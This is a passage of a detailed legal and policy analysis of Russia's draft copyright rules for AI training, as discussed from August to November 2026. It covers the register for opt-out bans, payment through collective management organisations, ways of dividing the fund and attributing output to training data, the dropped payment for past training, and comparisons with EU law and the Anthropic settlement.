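- In the draft that Vedomosti reported on 17 August, the rights holder could put it on the work itself, on a resource linked to the work, or on a special website run by a state agency.
- In the version of 23 August, which Kommersant obtained, the choice was between the rights holder's own website and the official portal of a collective management organisation.
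- In the November text, only the accredited organisation's website remains.

Kommersant also reported, incorrectly, that the AI law already requires a mark on the work itself. As Inc. Russia noted, the law has no rule on such notices, and the requirement came from the earlier draft.

For an author without a website, the changes matter less than one might expect, because each version gave her some central place to post a notice. Only the operator changed, from a state agency to a private organisation. She did lose the simplest option, a line on the book's copyright page, but it would have helped only with new editions, since she could not add it to copies already sold. She now has to know that the organisation's website exists and work out how to register there. A novelist in Argentina would have to do the same, and could object that the Berne Convention forbids countries from making the enjoyment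 of copyright depend on formalities. The Council might reply that the convention allows some limits on copyright, and that she is owed remuneration even if she never registers.

Under the 17 August draft, a label with a million tracks could have marked every file to forbid training. Danilov told Kommersant that this was unworkable for the label and for developers, who would have to look for marks on huge numbers of separate objects. A single statement on a linked resource might also have been enough under that draft, and under the 23 August version the label could perhaps have covered its whole catalogue with one page on its own website. In November the label lost that option. It can still ban training on its catalogue in an afternoon if the organisation accepts a spreadsheet, but if each track requires a separate form that takes one minute, a single employee would need about eight years.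 Inc. Russia reports that the government would set the requirements for publishing bans, which do not exist yet.

Danilov agreed that a central register would be easier to run, but wanted a state agency to run it rather than a private organisation. He called such an organisation essentially commercial, and said that deciding which works developers may train on comes close to a regulator's job. He has a point, because collective management organisations usually keep part of what they collect. Every ban takes a work out of the paid route, so the organisation that processes bans would have a financial reason to make them slow or inconvenient. The government could deal with this by setting deadlines and letting rights holders register in bulk.

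Developers dislike the register for other reasons. The Big Data Association, whose members include Avito, Sber and Yandex, told Kommersant that the register was "technically unfeasible". It said a developer cannot check billions of constantly changing objects against a separate database, and confirm who currently owns each one, before every stage of training. A person in the media business preferred a machine-readable ban at the source, which the developer's software could recognise when it collects the page.

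"Unfeasible" overstates the difficulty, since developers already compare huge numbers of documents with one another to remove duplicates, and software can recognise a recording from a few seconds of sound. The register would have to include something to compare, such as a digital fingerprint of each text or recording. A list of titles and names would be of little use, since hundreds of songs share a title. Checking ownership is harder, but much of that work could fall to the organisation, which has to know who owns each work in order to pay the owners.

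The best place for the notice depends on the kind of work. A ban on the novelist's website doesn't cover copies of her book on other people's sites, while an entry in a register could cover them all. For a newspaper, a machine-readable ban on its own website works much better, because new articles appear every hour and a developer's program may collect them before anyone has registered them. The 23 August version left room for both methods, but unfortunately the November text does not.

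### The AI Alliance's alternative

The AI Alliance proposed a different default in its letter of 27 August, according to Inc. Russia. Under its proposal, the Civil Code would let developers train on lawfully obtained or publicly available works without each rights holder's agreement, unless the material carries a technical ban. The Alliance argued that training collections are so large that developers often cannot tell who owns a work or to what extent they have used it, especially when it comes from abroad.

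Under this rule, if the novelist did nothing, the company could buy one copy of her e-book, train on it and owe her only the shop price. A notice on an organisation's website would not help her, because only a technical restriction would count.

The proposal would put the limit on exclusive rights in the Code, which avoids the Council's objection that only the Code can limit them. The Alliance is right that developers cannot ask every owner for permission, but this supports the draft's paid route as much as the Alliance's free one, because both let a developer train without asking. The difficulty of finding owners is a good reason to spare a company from negotiating with millions of people. That doesn't justify paying nothing, though it does make it harder to decide who gets the money.

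Danilov replied that an author's silence is not consent, and that putting technical bans on millions of songs, texts and videos is practically impossible. Article 1229(1) of the present Code supports his first point by providing that the absence of a prohibition does not count as permission. His second point is strongest for people who do not control the websites where their work appears. A novelist, for example, can hardly change the settings of an online shop or a pirate library.

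Danilov's first point also works against the draft, because a novelist who says nothing has not consented to paid training any more than to free training. The Council can answer that the paid route openly permits use without consent, rather than treating her silence as consent, and that Article 1229 lets the Code make such exceptions. That answers the legal objection, but it probably won't satisfy the music federation, which wants rights holders to decide whether a particular model may use their work.

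Krichevsky would change the default differently. In August he dismissed opt-outs and technical restrictions as a thicket in which the Europeans had spent ten years getting lost. He favoured collective management wherever individual consent is impossible, with mandatory payment to the author. Under such a scheme, the novelist might always be paid but could not refuse. This would be simpler to run than the draft, but it would do nothing for an author who objects to AI training on principle, or for a newspaper that does not want to help build its own replacement.

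### Whether a rights holder could enforce a ban

Krichevsky doubts that the ban would work. According to Inc. Russia, he argued in November that removing even one significant work from the training data could make a model less competitive, and that rights holders would struggle to check for and prove a breach. This suggests that developers would have a reason to ignore bans and little fear of being caught.

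The argument about competitiveness seems exaggerated for a single novel. A model that never trains on the book will still get its plot from reviews, and it can learn how Russian novelists write from thousands of other books. The argument is more plausible for a large encyclopedia or a major news archive, or if many rights holders forbid training at once.

Proof is a much more serious problem. The law professor Elena Grin told the radio news service NSN that without access to a developer's datasets, logs or internal documents, or an expert technical examination, it would be hard to show that the developer had trained on a particular work. The rights holder would have to prove that she owns the work and that it was available where the developer could have found it. She would also need some indication that it had entered the training data, and the developer holds nearly all the evidence of that.

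Finding a work in a known dataset doesn't prove that a particular company trained on it. The music federation's analysts searched a database kept by the American magazine The Atlantic and found hundreds of songs by Russian performers in two foreign music datasets, LAION-DISCO-12M and Sleeping-DISCO-9M. The rapper Basta had 193 tracks in the first and 104 in the second. But as Inc. Russia pointed out, a company may train on only part of such a collection, so Basta's label would still have to show that the company had used his songs.

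The model's answers can be better evidence. If it reproduces two pages of the novel, the company clearly had the text from somewhere. The company could still reply that it trained the model before the author posted the ban, or that the pages came from a fan site. And the model will not reproduce two pages of most books it was trained on.

Danilov blames gaps in the law. He told NSN that developers follow robots.txt, a file website owners use to ask automated programs to stay away from some or all of their pages, only if they choose to. He added that getting round such restrictions carries no liability. That claim is too broad, because Article 1299 of the Code prohibits bypassing technical protection such as the encryption on an e-book, but it is probably right about robots.txt, which doesn't block access. In his view, rights holders have no real protection unless the law makes developers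 identify the sources of their training data and holds them liable if they don't.

Requiring developers to publish a list of their training sources would strengthen the ban more than any change to where the notice goes. The novelist could check whether her book was on the list, and a false list would itself be a breach. The published outlines of the draft mention no such duty. Developers using the paid route may have to report what they train on so that the organisation can divide the money, but a company that had ignored a ban would leave the book off its report. Without disclosure, the ban would mainly restrain companies that intend to obey the law. That is still useful, because the large Russian developers have reputations and state contracts to protect, but it falls short of an unconditional right.

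### The opt-out in the European Union

European Union law has had an opt-out since 2019. Article 4 of that year's copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (automated analysis of large amounts of material) unless the rights holder has expressly reserved the right. For works online, the reservation should be machine-readable. A separate exception lets research organisations mine works for scientific purposes, and rights holders cannot opt out of it.

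If the novelist did nothing, a European developer could generally rely on Article 4 and pay her nothing. This default is closer to the Alliance's proposal than to the draft. But she could reserve her rights in a website's metadata or terms of use, without having to block access or go through a single organisation. Alexei Khakhunov, who runs the Russian AI company Dbrain, told Inc. Russia that he favours a similar system with a standard signal like robots.txt. He also wants developers to record their sources and prevent their models from repeating works word for word.

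The EU requires more disclosure than the reported Russian draft. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training content, though a summary is less useful to a novelist than a list of books. In November 2026 Jauns.lv, a Latvian news site citing the German agency dpa, reported that Germany wanted to make it easier for authors to opt out and to check whether companies had complied. Germany also proposed payments through collective management organisations where AI output competes with human work, while authors who refuse training could still negotiate their own licences. The European Commission plans to present its copyright proposals in the second quarter of 2027, shortly after the Russian draft is due to take effect.

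## How payments would be set, collected and divided

If a company trains on a novel without the novelist's consent, it would pay her through an accredited collective management organisation, which would first deduct its costs. The draft contains very little detail about the sums. According to Inc. Russia, the government would decide how large the payments are, how they are made and how they are divided. Vedomosti reported that the August draft also let the government decide how often the organisation distributes the money.

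Krasheninnikov wants this division of labour. He told reporters on 20 November that the Civil Code can simply establish the mechanism, and that a government decree should settle the methods and who applies them, according to Interfax. It makes sense to keep rates out of a code because they go out of date. But the decree would contain nearly everything that a novelist or a developer wants to know, and parliament may have to vote on the draft before the decree is written.

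Press reports often call the payment "compensation". Mikhail Semenov of Cloud.ru told Inc. Russia that "remuneration" is the correct term, because the Code uses "compensation" for infringement.

### Accreditation under Article 1244

A collective management organisation is a non-profit body that manages the rights of many authors, performers or other holders. Normally it can act only for those who have signed a contract with it. Gulzhan Zhumatova's *On the Participation of Collective Management Organizations in the Judicial Process* (2026) explains that state accreditation under Article 1244 of the Code also lets it collect money for people who have never contacted it. Zhumatova lists four accredited bodies: the Russian Authors' Society, the All-Russian Intellectual Property Organisation, the Russian Union of Rightsholders and UPRAVIS, an association for rights in art.

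Article 1244 lists the areas in which the state can accredit an organisation, and only one organisation can be accredited in each. The Russian Union of Rightsholders' *Civil Code of Russia. Articles 1244, 1245*, an English translation of an older version, lists six areas, including broadcasts of published music, composers' payments for film music and the resale of artworks. The draft would add another area, the right to be paid for the use of works in AI.

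In that translation, an accredited organisation is exempt from the limits of competition law but must report to the federal agency that supervises it. It must take reasonable steps to find the people it owes money to, and generally must accept them as members if they ask. These rules would presumably apply to the new organisation too.

Reports of the draft describe one new kind of accreditation, so a single organisation would probably handle novels, photographs, songs, films and forum posts. None of the four existing bodies has much experience with that mixture. In August two people at large media companies told Kommersant that they expected the Russian Authors' Society to get the accreditation. This is speculation, and the society did not reply to the newspaper. The Russian Union of Rightsholders seems about as plausible, since it already runs the most similar existing scheme.

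Under Article 1244, a rights holder without a contract can also withdraw from an accredited organisation's management by writing to it. The organisation then has three months to remove the works from its licences. It is unclear how this would work for AI, since the published outlines mention only that rights holders could ban training. The novelist might want to leave the organisation but still allow training, and bill the company herself at the official rate. Large publishers would probably like that option because it would spare them the organisation's deductions.

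Zhumatova dislikes management without a contract. She argues that an author who has not approached an organisation shows no intention of protecting her work or being paid for it. She also objects that the organisations charge for their services and that nobody outside can see how they divide the money. Her first argument isn't very convincing for AI, since most people whose writing is in a training collection don't know it is there. Her complaint about transparency applies fully to AI, and Nikita Danilov of the National Federation of the Music Industry asked for transparent distribution when the draft appeared in November.

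Collective management could also be voluntary. *The Use of Works for Training Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article in the journal Business Security, proposes that collective organisations license works for training only with the rights holders' prior permission. Developers would then have one office to deal with, but they would still have no access to the works of most people, who have not signed up.

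The organisation must also be able to collect from a company that refuses to pay. Accredited organisations may sue on behalf of an indefinite group of rights holders, but Zhumatova reviewed the rulings of Russia's Intellectual Property Court from 2013 to 2025 and found none that correctly applied this rule. Once an organisation lists specific works, the courts treat the owners as identifiable and no longer accept the claim as one for an indefinite group. The Supreme Court's guidance does allow such claims for the levy on recording equipment. Without similar treatment for AI, the organisation might have to prove which works the company used, and would lack evidence just as a novelist enforcing a ban would.

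### The levy on recording equipment

Under Article 1245, the manufacturers and importers of recording equipment and blank media pay for the music and films that Russians copy at home. The Russian Union of Rightsholders collects the money and describes the details in *Concerning the reward for the right to copy for personal purposes*. Government Decree No. 829 of October 2010 lists the goods and sets the levy at 1% for importers. Importers must sign a contract with the Union and report each shipment to it within ten days of the goods crossing the border. They owe the levy even if they refuse to sign.

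Richter (2011), in *State Permits for Collective Societies Issued*, puts the levy at 1% of the price of the goods and describes the Union's accreditation as in effect a governmental licence to collect fees. The film director Nikita Mikhalkov headed the Union when it was accredited.

Under the Code, authors get 40% of the proceeds, performers 30%, and the producers of recordings and films 30%. For example, an importer that brings in voice recorders worth 20 million roubles (an invented figure) pays 200,000 roubles. Before the Union's deductions, 80,000 of that goes to authors, 60,000 to performers and 60,000 to producers. Within each group, the money is supposed to be divided according to the actual use of the works. Nobody records what people copy at home, so the organisation has to estimate it. Zhumatova cites the view that the estimate should be based on statistics gathered under a special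 method.

The proposed Article 1245.1 would come right after this levy in the Code and resembles it. Under both, people use works without consent, the government sets the rate, an accredited organisation collects the money and rights holders share a common fund. Maxim Ali drew the same comparison in Kommersant in August and wondered whether rights holders would be happy with rates that the state usually sets.

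The levy can be criticized for ignoring what the buyer does with the equipment. Someone who fills a memory card with family photographs bears the same charge as someone who fills it with films, although the Code exempts exports and professional equipment. An AI fee would have the same fault if every developer paid a flat percentage of its revenue, because a company that had licensed all its training data would pay for it twice. The decree should therefore exclude works that a developer uses under a contract or a public statement.

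The levy is also much easier to calculate than an AI fee would be, because customs papers already show what an importer brought in and what it cost. For an AI fee, the organisation would have to rely on developers' reports and would need some power to check them.

The government does not always set the rates. In May 2023, the board of the Russian Authors' Society approved the society's rates for transmitting works over telephone networks. A government rate for AI would protect developers from an organisation that has no competitors and could otherwise charge what it liked, but it would also leave rights holders dependent on a government that wants cheap Russian models.

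### What the developer would pay

Semenov suggests charging a fixed fee for a dataset, a tariff based on the volume and quality of the material, or a share of what the model earns. Ali expects the organisation to divide the money according to the number of works. Krasheninnikov wants to count how often and how much people draw on a particular work. Some of these ideas determine the size of the fund and others how it is divided, so the government could combine them, for example by charging 1% of revenue and dividing the money according to the number of works.

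| Basis | What it would settle | Records needed | Must anyone trace answers to works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee per dataset | Size of the fund | List of datasets | No |
| Volume and quality | Size of the fund, and possibly its division | Inventory of works with their length and grade | No |
| Share of revenue | Size of the fund | Accounts for the model | No |
| Number of works | Division | Count of each holder's works | No |
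| How often and how far a work is called on | Mainly division | Logs of document searches, or estimates of each work's influence | Yes, unless the system looks up the work |

A fixed fee per dataset is the simplest to collect, but a dataset can be any size, from five hundred textbooks to most of the Russian internet. If the fee were the same for every dataset, a company that fine-tunes a small model would pay as much as Sber, and large developers would merge all their data into one dataset. If the fee grew with the size of the dataset, it would become a charge by volume.

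Volume is fairly easy to measure. Developers already count the tokens in their text, and they could count images or minutes of sound in much the same way. The decree would have to specify whether a company that trains on a novel four times pays once or four times. It would also have to set a rule for duplicates, since the same news agency report may appear on two hundred websites.

Quality is much harder to assess. Ali told Kommersant that valuing even a famous company's trademark leads to arguments, so he does not expect anyone to appraise huge numbers of small works. The government could instead set rates for broad grades of work, with one rate for scientific articles and another for forum posts. This would be crude, and every industry would lobby for the top grade, but it would still be better than asking an appraiser to price ten million texts.

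One advantage of a share of revenue is that rights holders earn more when the model does. The musician Dmitry Filatov complained to Kommersant in August that artists were one-off fuel for a big AI locomotive that would run forever. A yearly share would partly address that complaint. It would also charge nothing to a start-up that has not sold anything yet.

Revenue from a model can be difficult to identify. It is clear for a company that sells only chatbot subscriptions, but not for a bank that uses a model to answer its customers or a search engine that uses one to keep people on its pages. A developer that gives its model away would pay nothing under a revenue-based fee, even though it had used the works. A minimum fee based on volume would solve this, but would require a second calculation.

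The draft also does not specify how often a developer would pay. If the payment is for training, charging once per training run seems natural. But Article 1245.1 also covers storage and the operation of neural networks, so the government could justify an annual charge for as long as a company keeps its collection of works.

### Dividing the fund

Suppose the organisation has 10 million roubles to distribute after its deductions (all figures in this example are invented). It has only two rights holders to pay, a news agency with 100,000 short reports in the training data and the novelist, with one book.

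If each work counts equally, the organisation divides 10 million roubles by 100,001 works. Each work earns just under 100 roubles, so the agency gets about 9,999,900 roubles and the novelist about 100.

If the decree gave works different weights, a report might count as one point and the novel as 500, perhaps because the novel has 100,000 words and an average report has 200. The total would then be 100,500 points, worth about 99.50 roubles each. The novelist would get about 49,750 roubles, nearly five hundred times as much as with equal weights. The agency would get about 9,950,250, a loss of only about half a percent.

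The example shows why the choice of unit matters much more to individual authors than to large companies. Ali made a similar point by comparing a rights holder with 100,000 items to a single author. He called dividing payments by number of items mechanical, because one work can be worth many times more than another, but thought it would at least work.

He is right that the organisation could calculate payments this way, but it would also encourage people to split up their works. If the novelist could register her thirty chapters separately, she would get about 3,000 roubles instead of 100 for the same text. A poet with three hundred short poems would get even more. Weighting by length removes this incentive, but it rewards padding and undervalues the poet. The decree could combine the two methods, for instance by giving each kind of work a fixed share and dividing that share by length.

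A payment for a song would also have to be shared among its composer, lyricist, performer and label. The levy's 40%, 30% and 30% split could be used for this, though it would make little sense for novels, which have no performers.

### Counting how often people call on a work

Krasheninnikov told reporters that the decree should take account of how many times, and to what degree, people request a specific work. This is attractive because it resembles how streaming services pay for songs. If people keep asking a chatbot about the novelist's book, she would earn more than an author nobody asks about.

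Paying by use is quite practical for systems that look up documents, because the developer can log which documents the system opened and how much text it took from each. The organisation could then pay a newspaper for each article the system used.

The method fails when the model answers from its parameters, because the model does not retrieve the novel's text and there is nothing to count. The developer could count the questions that mention the book by name, but this would mostly measure how well known the book is. A request for a new detective story mentions no book, even though thousands of detective novels helped the model learn to write one. An author could also inflate the count with a program that repeatedly asks about her own book.

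Another problem is that if the organisation paid only for requests, a novelist whose book no user ever asked about would get nothing, although the draft counts training itself as use. Payment by requests fits better with Yandex's focus on what a model generates. The government could avoid the conflict by paying a small basic amount for every work and dividing only the rest by requests.

### Tracing an answer to the training data

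Semenov says it is practically impossible to establish which material influenced a particular result. Every text in a training run shifts the same parameters, so each parameter ends up reflecting an enormous number of works. An answer about lighthouses may be influenced by the novelist's chapter on lighthouses, an encyclopedia entry and a thousand other texts from which the model learned Russian grammar.

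Researchers nevertheless try to measure such contributions, in a field called training-data attribution. The most direct test is to retrain the model without the novel and see how the answer changes. Each test takes as much computing as the original training run, so nobody could repeat it for ten million works. The test can also give the wrong result. Suppose two reference books contain the same facts, and the model needs only one to answer correctly. Removing either book alone changes nothing, so both appear worthless, although removing both would make the answer wrong.

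The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, handles this case better. It considers every possible order of adding the works and averages how much each one improves the model when added. Each reference book then gets half the credit. This is a reasonable way to define a fair share, but calculating it exactly requires a separate model for every combination of works. Ten works have 1,024 combinations, and each additional work doubles that number.

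Influence functions are an approximation that takes less computation. They estimate how an answer would change if one training text had counted slightly more. The software calculates two directions in which the model's parameters could move, one that would make the answer more likely and one that would make the text more likely. If the two roughly agree, the text gets a high score. The score is g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(text), where each g is one of these directions and H describes how sharply the model's error curves around its present parameters. H is far too big to calculate exactly for a large model, so researchers approximate it. The scores can help to find influential texts, but they are estimates of very small changes and do not convert naturally into roubles.

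Another approach is to search the training data for the words of a model's answer. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds word-for-word matches in trillions of tokens within seconds. The institute can do this because it has the full training data for its own models. A match is good evidence that a passage was in the data, which would help with memorised lyrics. But it does not prove that the matching document caused the answer, and a common phrase may match thousands of documents. The search finds nothing useful for a new detective story that repeats no sentence from any novel.

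Semenov is right about an exact bill for each answer, but too pessimistic if rough estimates for large groups of works would do. A laboratory could train several small models, leaving news out of one and fiction out of another, and compare how well they perform. The government could use the results to set weights for each kind of work, and the organisation would divide the money within each group by the length of the works. The results might not carry over perfectly to a much larger model, but they would give the weights some basis other than lobbying.

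Even with better tracing, developers would need records of what they trained on, because all these methods require access to the training data, and most also require the model's parameters. No formula can reliably reconstruct a missing list of training data, and missing lists are a particular problem for older datasets.

### Deductions and unidentified holders

Ali describes the share that collective management organisations keep as small, but the legal limit is high. As of October 2024, an organisation could spend up to 45% of the money it collected on its expenses and put up to another 20% into special funds for rights holders, according to Denuo's *Russia's Ministry of Culture proposes to detail the procedure for applying the orphan works law* (2024).

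If both percentages apply to the whole sum, an organisation that deducted the maximum would leave only 35%. In the invented example, a fund of 10 million roubles before deductions would leave 3.5 million to divide. The novelist would get about 35 roubles under equal division and about 17,400 with the weights. An organisation could deduct less, and the special funds should benefit rights holders in some way. But the government should probably set a lower maximum for AI, because a few large developers would provide much of the money and collecting it should be cheap. Most of the work would be finding the recipients.

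Many copyright owners will be impossible to find. Since October 2024 Russia has had rules on orphan works, which are works whose owners nobody can identify or reach. Mikheeva, Kurbanov and Isaeva (2024), in *New regulation of orphan works in Russia*, explain that this includes works whose owner's name is known but who has no known address for legal notices. By that definition, the posts of nearly everyone who has used a nickname on a forum could count as orphan works.

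The licensing procedure in those rules would be unworkable for AI training. A user first has to look for the owner of each work, unless a register already lists it as an orphan, and then apply to an accredited organisation, which has 15 working days to decide. The nominal account, a bank account in which the organisation keeps an unknown owner's money, is more useful. An owner who turns up later can claim the money, minus certain expenses.

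The government could copy this for AI, but would have to decide what to do with unclaimed money. If the organisation eventually divided it among the known rights holders, most would go to large publishers and labels, which would then have a reason not to want other rights holders found. If the organisation kept the money, the account could grow very large while the novelist received 35 roubles. Spending the money on a better register of owners, or on grants for authors, might be the least bad choice.

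### Foreign rights holders

Foreign authors would also have a claim on the fund. Collective management organisations can agree with similar bodies abroad to represent each other's members. The Russian organisation could then send one payment to a society in Buenos Aires, for example, which would pay Argentine novelists. This works only if the foreign society manages the right to be paid for AI training, but many existing agreements were made for concerts and broadcasts. Sanctions have also made it difficult to move money between Russia and many Western countries since 2022.

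The draft would also extend a system that Russia promised to abolish. When it joined the World Trade Organization, Russia undertook to end collective management without a contract by 1 January 2013, five years after Part Four of the Civil Code took effect. Zhumatova reports that it never did. When Russian defendants raised the commitment in court, judges replied that it binds Russia only towards other WTO members and gives private parties no defence. Another member state could therefore object to the draft even if a Russian developer could not.

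### The cost to developers

Developers have warned since August that payments would make Russian models more expensive and less competitive, according to BFM. Timofei Voronin, an analyst at Moscow State University, agrees that paid use would raise the cost of preparing training data. He also considers paid use consistent with international practice, since companies such as OpenAI and Google buy access to the archives of media groups and platforms. Those companies choose which archives to pay for, so their example supports paying for large archives more than it supports paying for everything.

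The cost depends on rates that have not been set, so the figures here are again invented. At one rouble per thousand words, the novelist would earn 100 roubles for her book, which would hardly seem worth registering for. A developer that trained on a trillion words of protected text would owe a billion roubles. If it instead paid 1% of revenue, as importers of recording equipment do, and earned 10 billion roubles from the model, it would owe 100 million, and the novelist's share would fall to 10 roubles. Because a large model trains on so many works, any rate high enough to make an ordinary author rich would make the model extremely expensive.

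Voronin suggests a sensible way to reduce the problem. Developers would license large archives directly and pay through collective management only for smaller works, with separate rules for pirated material. A publisher with a valuable archive could negotiate its own price, and the common fund would no longer go mostly to whoever owns the most items. Authors outside the large archives would still receive small sums.

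Remuneration for training would also do little about the losses that worry authors most. The Higher School of Economics estimates losses of a trillion roubles and attributes more than 90% of them to fewer commissions and the replacement of human labour, Inc. Russia reports. A few roubles for each picture in the training data would replace little of the income an illustrator loses when her clients switch to an image generator. The government could set a higher rate to make up for some of this, but it would then be using a fee for copying as a tax on competition from AI, and developers would have a much stronger argument against it.

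## The one-off payment for past training and why it was dropped

The payments described so far would apply only to training from 1 March 2027. Developers have been training models on Russian books, songs and news for years, and between August and November 2026 the Codification Council considered whether they should pay for that past use too.

### From the August proposal to the November decision

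Vedomosti, which had seen a copy of the draft amendments, reported the proposal in mid-August. The draft would have required developers to pay rights holders once for works already used to train neural networks, under a procedure set by the government. Two people who knew about the discussions told the paper that Krasheninnikov's working group had written the draft.

The musician Dmitry Filatov told Kommersant that the proposal for a one-off payment was better than nothing but hasty, because nobody had asked the rights holders. Maxim Ali of the law firm Comply said that small rights holders, including ordinary internet users, might also want money, and that it was unclear how they would claim it.

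The developers opposed the one-off payment. Kommersant reports that the AI Alliance and the Big Data Association argued that nobody can reconstruct the old datasets and that the payment would threaten the competitiveness of Russian models. In its letter of 27 August, the Alliance also proposed free training by default and argued that paying for every text, picture and piece of music was practically impossible, according to Sostav.

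The drafters had not decided by November whether to require the payment. The text that the Council published before its meeting contained two versions of Article 2, which sets out the transitional rules. Developers would owe nothing for earlier training under one version and would make the one-off payment under the other, which URBC calls the alternative version. The working group included deputy ministers from both the culture and digital development ministries, so it may have left a disagreement for the full Council to resolve.

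Both versions were public, but the decision of 12 November is less well documented. Vedomosti reported that the Council had chosen the version without payment, citing its three unnamed sources. Krasheninnikov's spokesperson had not replied by publication. Krasheninnikov's public comment on the package that day promised creators "fair compensation" and a right to forbid, but Vedomosti's account of it contains nothing about past training.

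Sostav reports that Vedomosti's next article, a few days later, relied on a representative of the digital development ministry as well as the newspaper's own sources. The ministry published the original AI bill, so it had reason to welcome the outcome, but it would be strange for it to invent one, so the reported outcome seems reliable.

Sostav gives two reasons for dropping the payment: the law will not be retroactive, and it is technically difficult to calculate what developers would owe for past use. Lawyers consulted by Vedomosti added that the obligation to pay would have created unpredictable financial risks. Neither Sostav nor Kommersant attributes any of these reasons to a named member of the Council. The Council may also have wanted to get the draft through parliament faster, which should be easier without its most disputed clause. Krasheninnikov insists that the copyright rules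 take effect in March 2027, Interfax reported on 20 November.

### What developers would have owed

The proposal covered any use of works in training before the amendments took effect and left the government to decide the amount of the payment and nearly everything else.

The August draft was not limited to sovereign and national models, so a bank that adapted an open model for customer service in 2024 might have owed a payment, as might Sber for the Russian versions of GPT-3 it released in 2020. It is unclear how far back the duty to pay would have gone, or whether a company that trained five models on the same novel would have paid once or five times.

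A bigger gap was whether authors who received the payment could still sue over the past infringement. Suppose the novelist from the earlier examples had received 100 roubles for a model that a company trained on her book in 2024. If the payment was remuneration for lawful use, the company would have argued that it made the training lawful after the fact. If it was only an extra charge, the company could have paid into the fund and then paid again in court.

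Who gained when the Council dropped the payment depends partly on whether it would have ended old claims. A developer might have been glad to pay a modest sum to end them all. A novelist with good evidence that a company had copied her book might have done worse with such a deal than without it.

### Whether the law could reach back

Under Article 4 of the Civil Code, civil legislation applies only to relations that arise after it takes effect, unless a law expressly provides that it covers earlier ones. The rejected version of Article 2 would have been such a provision.

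The statement that the law will not have retroactive force is accurate, but it does not explain why the Council chose this. Under Article 4, developers owe nothing new for past training unless parliament says otherwise, which it could have done.

The law that introduced Part Four of Russia's Civil Code expressly applied the 70-year term of copyright protection to many works created decades earlier. It is a limited precedent for the one-off payment, because the longer term affected who could use old works in future and did not require anyone to pay for past use.

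The Constitution limits retroactive laws more firmly than the Code does. Article 54 bars them from creating or increasing liability, and Article 57 bars them from imposing new taxes. Neither article obviously covers remuneration that developers pay to authors. But a developer would argue that a compulsory charge for training it finished in 2023 is in effect a penalty or a tax, and a court might be somewhat sympathetic.

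The developers also have a better argument, based on the Constitutional Court's position. Since the 1990s the court has taken the view that laws should not normally apply retroactively to relations between private parties, because one side's interests cannot be sacrificed to those of another that has not broken the law. This principle seems to cover a payment from AI companies to authors for past training.

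However, the principle protects a party that has not broken the law. If copying whole books for training already infringed the exclusive right, as Vorozhevich thinks a court might well find, the developers who did it can't easily rely on it. Ali told Kommersant in August that Russia has no case law on the question. The Council could have defended a retroactive payment, but without knowing whether past training was lawful. That uncertainty seems a more serious legal difficulty than Article 4.

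### Whether old datasets have to be reconstructed

The second reason is that developers lack complete information about what they used to train each model. Without it, according to Kommersant, no one can calculate the payments or decide who should receive them.

It is plausible that companies lack records of the works they used for past training. A company that trained a model in 2021 may have collected web pages with one program, filtered them with another, merged them with a downloaded dataset and deleted the intermediate files. The engineers who did the work may have left. Nobody was paying for individual works, so the company had little reason to keep a list.

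That conclusion does not hold for every kind of payment, though. The government could calculate what a company owes without any list, by charging a percentage of a model's revenue or a fixed sum for each large model. Deciding who gets the money is a separate task. Lawyers quoted by Inc. Russia agreed that nobody could calculate a payment for each of millions of works, so they suggested fixed contributions from large developers as one possible compromise.

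Dividing the money is harder, but the levy on recording equipment shows that an organisation can do it roughly, from estimates.

Developers also know more about their old data than the argument suggests. When Yandex released its YaLM 100B language model in 2022, it published an approximate breakdown of the training text. About a quarter came from the Pile, the English-language collection described earlier, while about 12% was Russian news and 10% was Russian books. A novelist could not learn from this whether the model trained on her novel, but it would be enough to charge for books as a class and share the money among authors listed in a national catalogue.

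A flat levy like this has faults. The novelist would get the same share whether or not the company had trained on her book, and a company that had already bought licences for everything would pay twice. The AI specialist Roman Dushkin told Kommersant that developers use material that is either public or for sale, so they already pay for content and work from legally clean documents. He was exaggerating, because public pages cost nothing and buying a book does not include the right to copy it for commercial use. But some developers surely did pay for some of their data.

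The government could have dealt with that by letting companies deduct whatever they could prove they had licensed. The burden of missing records would then have fallen on the developers who failed to keep them, whereas cancelling the payment because records are missing benefits the developers with the worst records most.

The easier a levy is to administer, the less it has to do with anyone's particular work. If a company pays 1% of its revenue regardless of what it trained on, and an author receives a share whether or not her book was in the data, the payment begins to look like a special tax on AI companies to support the arts. That may be good policy, but it is harder to defend as payment for use, and it strengthens the constitutional objection. The developers' claim about what can be reconstructed is too strong, but there is a real choice between an accurate payment and a workable one.

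### Anthropic's settlement with authors

An American case gives some idea of what reconstruction involves. According to Kommersant, authors brought a class action in 2024 against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and in July 2026 the company paid them $1.5 billion under a settlement.

Anthropic had downloaded about seven million files from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The libraries had catalogues with titles, authors and book numbers, and the lawsuit forced the company to disclose what it had taken. The lawyers removed duplicates and kept only books that had a standard book number or an Amazon identifier and whose owners had registered them in time with the US Copyright Office. About 482,000 works remained, so the payment came to roughly $3,100 per work before legal fees.

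So it is possible to list half a million works several years after a company copied them. Russian developers who downloaded known collections could probably make a similar list, because catalogues of those collections still exist. Listing pages collected from the open web would be harder, because nobody catalogued them.

The American list was also easier to make than a Russian one would be. Registration gave the lawyers a public record of copyright owners and let them exclude a very large number of books. Copyright in Russia requires no registration, so a Russian fund would have a longer list and much worse information about the owners.

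The list only had to show which books Anthropic had downloaded, because the claim was about the downloading. It did not show what any model had trained on. In June 2025 the judge, William Alsup, had ruled that training on books and scanning printed books the company had bought were both fair use, the American doctrine that permits some uses of a work without permission. But he did not excuse building a permanent library from pirated copies, and the company settled before a trial on that point.

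This makes $3,100 a poor guide to the price of training. American courts can award between $750 and $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work. With 482,000 works, Anthropic faced a possible award of about $360 million to $72 billion. It paid to remove that risk and got a release from claims over past conduct.

A general levy has no such threat behind it, and it would also apply to a developer that had bought every book it used. At $3,100 per novel, or about 255,000 roubles at the mid-November 2026 exchange rate, a Russian company that had trained on 100,000 novels would owe more than 25 billion roubles for the novels alone. A government that wants Russian models would not set such a rate, which would also be hard to justify for copies obtained lawfully.

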